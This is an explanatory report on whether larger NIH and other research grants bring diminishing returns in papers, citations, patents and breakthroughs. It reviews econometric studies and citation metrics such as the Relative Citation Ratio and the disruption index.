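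The average laboratory in this study received $362,000 a year from NIH and produced 27 papers a year on the broad count. An extra $100,000 is 28% more money and brings 3% more papers, an elasticity of about 0.11. (Sattari and colleagues give 0.03, which appears to be the proportional gain per $100,000.) The elasticity is very low partly because many of the 27 papers had little to do with the PI's grants. Because the researchers fitted a straight line, they assumed that $100,000 adds the same number of papers in a small laboratory as in a large one, so they could not test whether the marginal return falls.

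The average citation score of a laboratory's papers hardly changed with funding. The best papers from better-funded laboratories were cited more both before and after the money came, which suggests selection. Sattari and colleagues warn that their estimates may still be too high, because NIH may spot laboratories that are about to become more productive and laboratories with new money may hire more capable people.

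*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) uses a related method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output among funded researchers with the change among others. Education researchers with US National Science Foundation grants published more papers after winning, in all four of the agency's divisions studied. Citations per paper fell, clearly in three of the four. The study compares having a grant with not having one, so it does not show how output varies with grant size.

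Mairesse and colleagues followed their 240 PIs from 2000 to 2010, using one university's records of public grants from several agencies. They credited a paper to a grant only if the grant had paid a doctoral student or postdoc who co-wrote the paper with the PI, which leaves out many papers that the PI would have published anyway. The elasticity of papers with respect to funding was 0.44 when they compared different PIs and 0.33 when they compared each PI with the same PI in other years. The average impact factor of the journals fell as a PI's funding rose, with an elasticity of −0.11, so the elasticity for papers weighted by impact factor was about 0.22.

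Selection that exaggerated returns could explain the fall from 0.44 to 0.33, but measurement error could also explain it. Fixed effects discard the large, lasting differences in funding between PIs and keep the small changes from year to year. If those changes are only as large as the errors in the data, the errors halve the estimated slope. This is a serious possibility here because the researchers estimated annual funding by dividing each grant's total direct costs evenly over its years, and actual spending may have been less even.

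To deal with this, Mairesse and colleagues used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects a scientist's output only by changing the scientist's funding. With instruments, the estimated elasticity of a grant's papers with respect to its own size rose from 0.33 to 0.43, as it should if errors had been flattening the slope. But one of the instruments was the number of grants the PI held, which probably affects output in ways other than through money. More grants also mean more proposals and progress reports, which Mairesse and colleagues themselves offer as a reason why other grants reduce a grant's output.

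Good instruments are hard to find. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024), a study of 9,501 grants in American social science, reports that funding raises output and impact. One of its instruments is a scholar's power within the discipline, which could easily help the scholar publish with or without a grant.

### Winning and losing at the cutoff

NIH's review panels score applications, and each institute funds them more or less in order of rank until its money runs out. The last application funded and the first one rejected are probably about equally good, so a difference in the applicants' later output is mostly due to the grant. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used this cutoff to estimate the effect of winning an NIH grant. A grant worth about $1.7 million added about one paper over the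 next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers without it.

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect is small because rejected applicants often find other money. If a typical rejected applicant raised $1.3 million elsewhere, winning a $1.7 million grant would increase a laboratory's funding by only $400,000, so the extra paper would have cost $400,000 instead of $1.7 million. The replacement money might otherwise have gone to another scientist. In that case the comparison understates the NIH grant's benefit to science as a whole, because some of that benefit went to people outside the study.

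Other studies comparing funded and unfunded applicants have also mostly found small effects. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues used reviewers' evaluations to adjust for the quality of 1,263 proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund. According to Mairesse and colleagues' summary, winning a grant raised annual publications by 3–5% and citation-weighted publications by 5–8%. Mairesse and colleagues also cite a study of the US National Science Foundation's economics grants that found modest gains, except among young scientists.

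Young scientists may find it harder to replace a lost grant. Williams's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* describes a 2018 study of applicants just above and below the cutoff for an early-career award. Those who narrowly missed the award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly won it, partly because they were less likely to apply again. So replacement funding is a better explanation for established NIH applicants than for beginners.

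The explanation also fits poorly with *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British awards. Winners later had about 1.2 standard deviations more research income as PIs than unsuccessful applicants, but the study found no significant difference in papers or citations. However, it weighted unsuccessful applicants to resemble winners on recorded characteristics and did not use a cutoff, so its result is more vulnerable to unrecorded differences between the groups.

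Even a comparison of applicants near the cutoff can mislead if it follows only some of them. *Largest study of its kind*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), covers more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. Among people near the cutoff who applied again, those who had lost the first time had more citations than those who had won. RoRI's team thinks it more likely that losers tended to reapply only if their research had gone well in the meantime than that failure had motivated them. If so, the study is comparing the most successful losers with a broader group of winners.

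### Lotteries and interruptions

A lottery removes selection, provided the analyst follows everyone who entered. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by shortlisting applications through peer review and then drawing winners at random. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers from these draws for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% range 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

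The trial is too small to settle much. Its estimated range for the effect on papers runs from a fall of a third to a rise of more than a third, which includes Jacob and Lefgren's 7%. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a similar lottery would need about 5,000 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% effect. HERC, the Oxford health economics centre whose researchers took part in the study, is now working with the British Academy, which also awards small grants by lottery.

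Funding delays are another test because a laboratory may lose money for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payrolls to tax and earnings records. After NIH funding lapsed for more than 30 days, people in laboratories with a single R01 were 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, a 40% increase.

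The Good Science Project, an American group that promotes reform of science funding, notes in its account of the study that laboratories with several grants can cover a gap in one with money from another. This is some evidence that money matters most to a laboratory that has little of it. But the study measured careers, not scientific output, and a sudden gap may do more damage than a permanently smaller budget that the PI can plan for.

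### More money for a research area

Where NIH's cutoff happens to fall also affects how much money each research area receives. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this variation to study the effect of NIH funding on patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They defined a research area by the institute that funded the work, which roughly corresponds to a disease, and the panel that reviewed it, which roughly corresponds to a branch of science. The average area had 11 grants in a year, worth $41 million over their lifetimes.

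Azoulay and colleagues looked at applications within 25 places of an institute's cutoff and assumed that, by luck alone, half of each area's applications in that range would win. Suppose an area has ten such applications and seven win instead of five. At an average of $1.6 million per grant, the area receives a windfall of $3.2 million. They used these windfalls as an instrument for the area's total funding. A windfall in one year did not predict the area's funding in the year before or after, which supports the assumption that it was luck.

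An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants, with an uncertainty range from about zero to 5.4. An estimate that used similar controls but not the windfalls was higher, at 3.6. Selection would raise the estimate in this way, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The 2.7 figure covers all patents related to the area's research, whether or not they cite NIH-funded papers, so it accounts for any company research that public money displaces.

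About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had paid to study. Comparisons that count only a laboratory's own papers miss such benefits. Important patents were much rarer. Each $10 million added about 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or approval, or one for every $128 million.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of related patents with respect to NIH funding was 0.44. They fitted a straight line, on which every $10 million adds the same number of patents, so the estimate is not evidence of diminishing returns. The elasticity is below 1 because companies would have taken out many of the patents without the NIH money. When the researchers counted only patents that cited the funded work, it rose to 0.72.

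### From these estimates to the third grant

The cutoff studies estimate the effect of winning a grant on applicants near the funding cutoff. Some of these applicants have no other grant and some have several, so an average does not show how the effect varies with existing funding. Azoulay and colleagues estimate the effect of funding a few more projects in a research area, but those projects may belong to different laboratories. Neither approach measures what a third grant adds to the output of a laboratory that is already well funded.

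Mairesse and colleagues come closer, because they estimated how a PI's grants affect one another. In their preferred model, a grant's papers are proportional to:

(its own funding)^0.43 × (funding from the PI's other grants)^−0.19

Suppose a PI with two equal grants wins a third of the same size. Each original grant now produces 12% fewer papers, because the PI's funding from other grants has doubled from one grant to two. Three grants at 88% of the former rate produce 31% more papers than two did, for 50% more money. The average impact factor of the journals publishing the papers falls by about 13% on the corresponding estimates, so papers weighted by impact factor rise by only about 14%.

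On this calculation, a third grant adds about 63% as many papers as each of the first two had been producing. The decline is much gentler than in Lorsch's NIGMS figures, where a third R01 added only a fifth as many papers as a first. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a single elite university and depends on the doubtful instruments described above. But it fits the suspicion that Lorsch's way of crediting papers to grants exaggerated the decline.

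### The experiment NIH could run

When NIH again proposed to limit grants per scientist in 2026, the Good Science Project replied in *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* that the studies NIH had cited showed correlation, not causation. It suggested that NIH randomly assign proposals to two tracks, only one of which would favour new investigators and those with only one grant. NIH could then see over time whether spreading the money more widely led to different results.

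This trial would test the policy directly. Based on Lorsch's averages, each grant moved from a PI who would have held it as a third R01 to a scientist with none would be expected to add four papers. If the new recipient's grant added only one paper, as Jacob and Lefgren found for applicants near the cutoff, there would be no gain. The trial's result would also include the effect of funding lower-ranked applicants, which cannot be determined from any estimate of b.

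NIH would have to count the output of everyone who applied, because rejected scientists keep publishing too. It would also do better to randomise PIs than proposals. A PI with one proposal in each track might lose in the first and win in the second, which would make the difference between the tracks harder to detect. Randomising whole review panels would also capture some of the benefits that pass between laboratories in the same area, but it would leave fewer units to compare.

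Britain's Metascience Unit, which the government set up in 2024 to study research funding, has already produced evidence on partly random awards, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The size of the trial is a bigger obstacle than the novelty of random allocation. Most applicants would get the same decision in either track, so the average difference between the tracks would be smaller than the effect of a grant on one scientist. NIH would need many thousands of applicants to detect that difference. The Good Science Project would prefer to measure genuine discoveries instead of papers, but discoveries are rarer and would take longer to recognise.

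A trial with two tracks, one that favoured scientists with few grants and one that didn't, would show which was better, but it could not show whether a limit should be $400,000 or $1 million, or two grants or four. To learn that, NIH would need several tracks that favoured these scientists to different degrees.

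## What publications and citations count, and what they miss

Nearly all the studies described so far measured science by counting papers or citations. A count of papers gives a minor report the same weight as a major discovery. Citations roughly indicate how much other scientists used a paper, but citation habits differ between fields, and older papers have had more time to be cited. Analysts have therefore tried several measures, but some would make a laboratory's returns appear to diminish even if they were constant.

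### What happens when a laboratory doubles its output

If a laboratory's funding doubles and it publishes twice as many papers of the same quality, its returns are constant. The table shows how each measure would change in this case.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of papers | Doubles |
| Total citations | Doubles |
| Number of highly cited papers | Doubles |
| Share of papers that are highly cited | None |
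| Average journal impact factor | None |
| Citations to the most cited paper | Rises, but does not double |

The shares and averages used in the Quebec and Norwegian studies have the problem that they do not respond to the number of papers. Citations to the most cited paper have a less obvious problem, which is that they can rise more slowly than the number of papers. Suppose one paper in ten gets 100 citations and the rest get 10. The most cited of ten papers then averages 69 citations and the most cited of twenty averages 89, a rise of 30%. If doubling funding doubled the number of papers, returns would be constant, but an analyst who plotted citations to the most cited paper against funding would find an elasticity of about 0.38. Fortin and Currie's slopes of 0.57 to 0.79 for Canadian researchers' most cited papers are therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that laboratories become less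 efficient as they grow.

### How NIH calculates the relative citation ratio

Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, explain the four-step calculation NIH uses to adjust a paper's citations for its field and age. They define the field as the other papers cited alongside it in later papers' reference lists.

1. Divide the paper's citations by the number of years since publication, leaving out the year it appeared. This is the article citation rate.
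2. Average the citation rates of the journals that published the co-cited papers. This is the field citation rate.
3. Take all R01-funded papers from the same year and fit a straight line that predicts the article rate from the field rate. The line gives the paper's expected citation rate.
4. Divide the article rate by the expected rate.

As formulas:

expected citation rate = intercept + slope × field citation rate

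RCR = article citation rate / expected citation rate

Suppose a paper from 2010 had 60 citations by the end of 2015, or 12 a year, and a field citation rate of 8. If the line has an intercept of 1.2 and a slope of 0.6, the expected rate is 6 and the RCR is 2. The paper was cited at twice the rate of the average R01-funded paper in a comparable field.

NIH-funded papers on neurological function appear in journals with lower impact factors than papers on cell biology and collect fewer citations a year, but Hutchins and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' field-adjusted RCRs. They also found that a journal's impact factor can be a poor guide to the papers in it. The typical NIH-funded paper in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* (impact factor 1.6) had a higher RCR than the typical one in *Nucleic Acids Research* (impact factor 7.1).

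The Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) correlated with experts' ratings in three sets of papers, the largest containing 2,193. In the set rated by NIH scientists, the raters' overall scores depended most on a paper's likely impact. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the RCR measures influence than that a high RCR indicates sound research.

NIH scores a PI by adding up the RCRs of their papers. It calls this sum the "weighted RCR" in the fact sheet for iCite, its free online calculator. The annual weighted RCR is this sum divided by the number of years. A PI with 20 papers in five years and an average RCR of 1.5 scores 6 a year. One paper with an RCR of 10 adds as much as ten average papers.

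For the whole agency, though, the weighted RCR is close to a count of papers. NIH sets the average RCR of R01-funded papers at 1, so a thousand of them have a total RCR of about 1,000, however important their findings are. The measure can show which grantees receive more citations, but not whether grantees as a group are doing better science than they did ten years ago.

### The 2017 critiques

Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, objected to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. A paper's citations per year since publication should fall as it ages, because scientists eventually stop citing most papers. This would lower the scores of established researchers. If those researchers also have the most funding, it would make returns to funding look worse than they are.

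In NIH's reply, *Additional support for RCR*, Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017) followed NIH-funded papers from 1991 and found that their relative citation ratios (RCRs) were stable up to 2014. Scores that changed significantly usually rose. This is a good answer for papers as recent as those in NIH's funding studies.

Janssens and colleagues also found that about 80% of the papers in a typical co-citation network had been cited alongside the original paper only once, and that most of these were on other topics. Hutchins and colleagues replied that leaving them out changed the field citation rate by no more than 5%, but made the network so small that the rate became unstable. If so, defining a field this loosely does little to distort the measure.

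Another objection was that the field rate is essentially an average of impact factors, the measure NIH wanted to replace. This is partly fair, but NIH averages over the journals of all the co-cited papers, so a paper gains nothing from appearing in a famous journal.

Hutchins and colleagues did not directly answer the objection about the straight line. If the field rate were a good estimate of a paper's expected citations, the line would have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. The actual intercepts ran from 0.12 to 1.95 and the slopes from 0.50 to 0.78, so the field rate is evidently a rough estimate that needs a large correction. This probably matters less when NIH compares its own grantees, because NIH fits the line to their papers.

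The clearest weakness of the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) is how it scores very recent papers, since dividing citations by one year instead of two doubles the score. After the critique, NIH changed iCite to show an RCR for any paper with at least five citations and to mark scores for papers less than 18 months old as provisional.

In a separate commentary, *The data and analysis underlying NIH's decision to cap research support*, Janssens and two other colleagues also questioned the Grant Support Index (GSI), NIH's points score for grants. NIH had set its proposed limit at 21 points, equal to three R01s, after plotting the annual weighted RCR against the GSI. Janssens and colleagues argued that NIH should have checked that threshold by analyzing new data.

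The points can mislead when PIs share grants. In the early version of the schedule that Lauer presented, the only PI on an R01 received 7 points, but if two PIs shared it, each received 6. Each might then have half the money but 86% of the points that a sole PI would get. If the best-funded PIs share more of their grants than others do, the points overstate their resources and make their returns look too low. But joint papers may also count in full for both PIs, which makes their returns look higher.

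### Who gets credit for a paper

Analysts link papers to grants through the papers' acknowledgements, which are unreliable. Authors forget grants and mistype grant numbers. They also have a reason to name every grant they hold, since having papers credited to a grant helps them renew it. When a paper names several grants, each grant's apparent output depends on how the analyst divides the credit.

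Suppose a PI with grants A and B publishes eight papers. The PI then wins a third grant, C, of the same size and publishes ten papers over the next period. Six of the ten acknowledge all three grants, with A named first. Two acknowledge only A, one only B, and one only C.

| Rule for credit | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every grant named | 8 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
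| All credit to the first grant named | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The third grant looks as productive as the second if each grant named on a paper gets full credit or an equal share. It looks only an eighth as productive as the first if the first grant named gets all the credit. None of these three rules gives the marginal return, which an analyst can find only by comparing the PI's total output with and without the grant. Output rose from eight papers to ten, so the third grant added two, half the average for A and B.

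Counting each paper once per PI, as Berg did at NIGMS, avoids having to divide credit among one person's grants. But a paper by three PIs then counts three times, which inflates the output of laboratories that collaborate a lot. The choice of counting rule can greatly affect the results. Sattari and colleagues found a far smaller gain from extra money when they counted only papers that acknowledged the grants.

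### Do similar curves confirm one another?

Wahls defends the NIH studies in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, writing that their various measures of productivity "support similar conclusions". In the NIH-wide analysis, marginal returns fell at high levels of funding whether productivity was measured by a PI's highest, median or annual weighted RCR.

The three measures use the same papers, citations and links between papers and PIs, so they are not independent checks, and any mistake in the links affects all of them. The highest RCR and the median RCR also fail the doubling test. If a laboratory's extra money buys more papers of the same quality, its highest RCR rises more and more slowly and its median RCR does not rise at all. Only the annual weighted RCR could have shown constant returns, so the case for diminishing returns depends mostly on that curve.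 The agreement between the measures is still useful, because a few papers with very high scores can distort a sum but hardly affect a median.

Berg met the same difficulty in 2011, when he compared the review scores of 789 R01s with nine measures of output. "Of course, the metrics are not independent of one another," he wrote on the NIGMS blog. But total citations had the most statistically significant relationship with reviewers' scores, while the number of highly cited papers had one of the least significant.

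A better check would use a different kind of output. Zheng, Yang and colleagues did this in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, which examined whether NIH gets more for its money from its own laboratories or from grants to universities and other institutions. They studied about 98,600 projects from 2009 to 2019 and the 621,138 papers that acknowledged them. After adjusting for topic and the PI's record, they found that, per dollar, outside grants produced more papers and a higher total RCR, while NIH's own laboratories produced more citations from clinical research. NIH's longer projects were less focused on humans than the outside ones, so doing more research on people does not seem to explain its lead in clinical citations.

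So the better investment depends on the measure, even when every measure comes from the same set of papers. Zheng and colleagues did not compare large and small laboratories, and their results don't show whether NIH's curves would also change if they plotted clinical citations. Those citations take about seven years to build up, so Berg's first study, which counted papers for less than four years, would have missed most of them even if he had looked for them.

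### Outputs that papers do not record

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) told NIH that publications are an essential indicator but that counts alone do not capture a scientist's full contribution. Lauer's 2017 presentation had also listed mentorship, patents and clinical guidelines as possible measures.

The largest omission from publication and citation counts is probably the people whom laboratories train. According to Owen-Smith, a University of Michigan researcher who studies university payrolls, federal grants paid nearly 122,000 people on 24 American campuses in fiscal year 2016, and just over 47% of them were students or trainees. Among research-trained students who had left 21 of those campuses, 62% worked in the private sector, where much of their work never appears in a journal.

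Counting trainees as output could favor large laboratories, depending on how fast the number of trainees grows with funding. The earlier laboratories with b = 0.5 publish 10 papers on $200,000 and 20 on $800,000. If a funder values one trained scientist as much as two papers, and the smaller laboratory trains two people while the larger trains eight, their outputs are worth 14 and 36 papers, and the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If both train two, the outputs are worth 14 and 24 papers, and the elasticity falls to 0.39. Large laboratories clearly employ more trainees. But Lauer found no relationship between a mentor's funding and the number of former trainees who had recently won a first major NIH grant, so the effect of counting trainees may depend on whether the funder values all of them or only future PIs.

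Leaving out data and tools probably understates the output of large projects more, because they more often build resources for other people to use. Citations capture some of this work. NIH set up the Human Microbiome Project in 2007 to create shared resources for studying the body's microbes. The project's papers from 2009 to 2011 had an average RCR of 2.30, compared with 1.23 for other papers on the human microbiome. But scientists who use a database or software do not always cite it.

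Clinical development is also easy to undervalue when counting papers. The Good Science Project gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it, but it was of little use until Howard Florey and others had spent years on trials and manufacture. Work like that often needs a large team and may produce few papers for its cost.

Counting negative results could strengthen or weaken the case for diminishing returns. A laboratory that shows an idea to be wrong may save others from trying it, but journals are less likely to publish such findings. Large laboratories can better afford projects that may fail, so they may have more unpublished failures. They may also find it easier to abandon a failure without reporting it, because they have other results to publish.

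### When papers become cheaper to write

AI tools that draft text make papers easier to write without necessarily making the research behind them easier to do. Almost all the papers counted in the funding studies described here appeared before such tools were widely used, so the tools did not distort those results, but they could distort the results of later studies.

The effect on the elasticity depends on which laboratories' output grows proportionally more. If every PI publishes 50% more papers, the elasticity stays the same. If AI instead helps each PI write five more reviews and commentaries, which need no laboratory work, the two laboratories with b = 0.5 publish 15 and 25 papers instead of 10 and 20, and the elasticity falls to 0.37. If the larger laboratory had a backlog of results that its PI had no time to write up, its output might double to 40 papers while the smaller laboratory's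 rises only to 12, and the elasticity would rise to 0.87. Returns seem to diminish faster with the extra reviews and nearly stop diminishing with the backlog, although the experiments are the same.

The RCR does little to correct for inflated paper counts. Because NIH resets the average to 1 for each year's R01-funded papers, doubling the number of papers would double the total weighted RCR, even if grantees only split the same findings among more papers. If AI also speeds up the research itself, some of the extra papers will reflect additional research, but neither a paper count nor the RCR can distinguish them from the rest.

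Easier writing causes a similar problem in grant applications, and NIH has already acted on it. Case Western Reserve University's *NIH limits PIs to six applications per year* reports that in 2025 NIH limited each PI to six applications a year and issued guidance on using AI to prepare them. *Science* attributed the limit to fear of AI-generated proposals. The limit shows that NIH expected more applications than it could usefully review, but it doesn't show how many extra papers the same tools produce.

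The Good Science Project argues that NIH distorts science when it judges success by papers and citations. It cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. AI makes this worse by making extra papers easier to produce. A funder deciding whether a third grant is worthwhile will have more reason to ask experts to judge a sample of each laboratory's best work. Expert review costs far more than counting, but its results are harder to inflate by writing faster.

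## Breakthroughs: whether well-funded elite laboratories produce more than their share

If a few discoveries account for most of the value of science, maximising papers per dollar may be the wrong goal for a funder. A laboratory that publishes little for its money could still be the best investment if it sometimes produces a discovery that transforms a field. But even a funder that cares only about breakthroughs needs to know how a laboratory's chance of producing one changes with its budget.

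### One large laboratory or two smaller ones

Suppose a laboratory with $400,000 a year has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, and the chance grows with the square root of its funding (b = 0.5). Doubling its budget raises the chance to 1.41%. If the extra $400,000 goes to a second, equally good laboratory that works independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Funding the second laboratory is therefore the better choice, however valuable a breakthrough is. Fortin and Currie's comparison of Canadian researchers' best papers also suggested that spreading funding more widely is better.

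The order can reverse if the assumptions change, as the table shows.

| Assumption | One laboratory with $800,000 | Two with $400,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 1.41% | 1.99% |
| Both depend on the same idea being right | 1.41% | 1% |
| The work costs at least $600,000 | 1.41% | 0% |
| One scientist is five times as likely to succeed, and the funder knows which | 1.41% | 1.2% |

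In the last case, the large laboratory belongs to the better scientist. Giving that scientist all the money is better than an equal split if the weaker scientist is less than about 42% as likely to succeed. Under the rule for dividing money among unequal scientists, however, the weaker one would still get a small grant.

Breakthroughs are too rare for anyone to measure directly how likely a laboratory is to produce one. A funder would need to follow about 11,000 laboratories of each size to have an 80% chance of telling a breakthrough rate of 1% from one of 1.41%. Researchers therefore study more common outcomes, such as very highly cited papers.

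### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American non-profit, gives selected biomedical scientists generous support for years at a time. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. These prizes were too small to sustain a laboratory, so the winners still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere.

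Before HHMI appointed them, the Hughes investigators had already published an average of 8.5 papers among the 1% most cited for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To make the comparison fairer, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled Hughes investigators in characteristics such as NIH funding, type of laboratory and number of highly cited papers. They also dropped 4 Hughes investigators whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners whom HHMI would have been very unlikely to choose. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

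The table gives their estimates of the effect of an appointment. The last column shows what the elasticity would be if an appointment doubled a laboratory's total funding and money alone caused the gain.

| Type of paper | Increase in number | Elasticity if funding doubled |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 39% | 0.48 |
| Top 25% by citations | 31% | 0.39 |
| Top 5% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Top 1% | 97% | 0.98 |

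The gain was largest for the most cited papers, so counting all papers would have missed much of the benefit. The 97% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215%. A simpler before-and-after comparison, without the weighting, gave an increase of 44%.

Even a 97% increase in top-1% papers does not show that Hughes investigators produced more than their share relative to their funding. It means that one Hughes laboratory produced about as many of these papers as two comparable laboratories without HHMI support. If the appointment doubled a laboratory's funding, the laboratory produced about the same number per dollar as comparable laboratories, and if it more than doubled the funding, the laboratory produced fewer. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that Hughes investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

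Selection may also explain part of the gain. Hughes investigators' output was already unusually high in the years just before their appointment, and HHMI's expert panels may have noticed promise that their publication records did not yet show. In that case, the study would be better evidence that a funder can identify exceptional scientists than evidence that extra money makes them more productive.

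Hughes investigators also trained more future prize winners per person. The 73 investigators trained 83 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. But talented students may have sought out Hughes laboratories. Each group had only one Nobel Prize winner, too few for a useful comparison.

### Money, time and freedom to fail

An HHMI appointment differs from an R01 in more than the amount of money. At the time of the study, most appointments ran for five years and HHMI typically renewed them at least once, while an R01 usually lasted three to five years. HHMI's policy was to fund "people, not projects", so investigators could drop an idea that wasn't working. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of support while they looked for other money.

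HHMI also tolerated early failure. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had published more were no more likely to pass the first review, but they were more likely to pass the second. Since every investigator received money, time and freedom together, the study cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

The two groups' output stayed close for three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five. This suggests that how long funding lasts matters, because many ordinary grants would have come up for renewal before the benefit appeared. But extra money also takes time to produce papers, so the delay does not rule out an effect of the larger budgets.

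The evidence for freedom comes from the scientists' choice of subjects. Judging by the standard subject terms attached to their papers, Hughes investigators worked on newer topics after their appointment than the comparison group did, and moved further from their earlier work. A wider range of journals also cited them. A bigger budget could have helped them enter new areas, but would not by itself have given them a reason to leave the old ones.

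The evidence that Hughes investigators took bigger risks is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues report that they published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had published before. But their total output rose by about as much, so flops made up a similar share of their papers. Some failed projects will have produced no paper, and this measure would miss them.

The geneticist Mario Capecchi benefited from freedom without extra money, but he had to go against his reviewers' advice to get it. In 1980 he asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant, and Capecchi spent most of his effort on the third project anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work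 won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if the project had failed.

A funder could separate the effect of budget size from that of HHMI's terms by giving some scientists large budgets on ordinary terms and others ordinary budgets on HHMI's terms. If most of the gain came from the terms, the funder could get it without making laboratories larger. Expanding HHMI's own model would be harder. Azoulay and colleagues warn that it may not suit less exceptional scientists and that its detailed feedback takes up a lot of leading researchers' time.

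### NIH's own laboratories

Scientists in NIH's in-house laboratories work on terms somewhat like HHMI's. They do not apply for grants, and outside experts review their past work, usually every four years. Their projects also tend to receive more money. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) report that 29% of in-house projects received less than $1 million in total, compared with 59% of projects at universities and other outside institutions. These figures come from *Analysis of the comparative strengths of intramural and extramural grant funding mechanisms*, an early version of their study of NIH projects.

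In-house projects initially produced about 1.5 more papers each, but this lead later faded. Secure funding and larger projects did not produce more citations for the money, except from clinical research.

The comparison probably favours universities, because they pay some research costs themselves, including part of the cost of student labour, while NIH has to cover the full cost of its own laboratories. A university project may therefore cost society more than it costs NIH.

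The study did not count breakthroughs, and total citations can miss them. Zheng and colleagues note that NIH's in-house research contributed to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and that other vaccine developers used its method of stabilising a viral protein. One such success could outweigh a large difference in citations per dollar. But this one example does not show how often in-house laboratories produce breakthroughs, or whether university laboratories would have produced more with the same money.

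### Famous large laboratories

Defenders of large laboratories often point to particular cases. The Good Science Project mentions the laboratories of Robert Langer (drug delivery), David Baker (protein design) and Jennifer Doudna (CRISPR gene editing). It quotes a friend who suggests that a big laboratory can act as a "bubble", protecting a group for a time from the pressures of the surrounding institution.

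These cases show that large laboratories can do outstanding work and that a uniform limit might harm some of the best. They do not show that size caused the success. People remember these laboratories because they succeeded, and success attracts money and students. A fair test would examine how large each laboratory was when it made its main discoveries and how many equally large laboratories achieved nothing comparable.

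The best-funded 10% of NIH investigators receive about 40% of the money, so they produce more than their share of breakthroughs only if they account for more than 40% of them. Katz and Matter found that the top tenth published nearly twice as many papers as the next tenth, but paper counts do not show whether they produced more breakthroughs per dollar.

Citations and prizes are also imperfect measures of breakthroughs. Katz and Matter argue that well-funded laboratories can pursue more projects at once, which gives them more chances to publish in prestigious journals, where papers attract more citations. They also argue that Nobel Prizes are not an independent check on citations. A well-funded laboratory's lead on both measures may therefore partly reflect its prominence.

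### Small teams and disruptive papers

Much of the evidence for spreading money comes from research on the number of authors per paper, which NIH cited in support of its 2026 proposal. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They found that small teams were more likely to send research in a new direction, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

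They measured this with the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had proposed in 2017. The idea is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later scientists will cite it without citing the work it built on. For each paper, the index uses three counts of later papers:

- F, those that cite the paper but none of its references
- B, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
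- R, those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The formula is:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, the index is 6/20, or 0.3. It ranges from −1, when every later paper cites the work alongside its references, to 1, when they all cite the work without its references.

A paper can have a low score and still be important. In their preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) contrast two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced the idea of self-organised criticality, and later papers mostly cited it without citing earlier work. The other reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted. Later papers nearly always cited it together with earlier work, yet it helped win a Nobel Prize.

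In the preprint by Wu and colleagues, papers by one author were as likely as papers by five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Differences between researchers explained only part of the pattern, since nearly two-thirds of the effect remained after comparing papers by the same scientist and adjusting for the papers' content.

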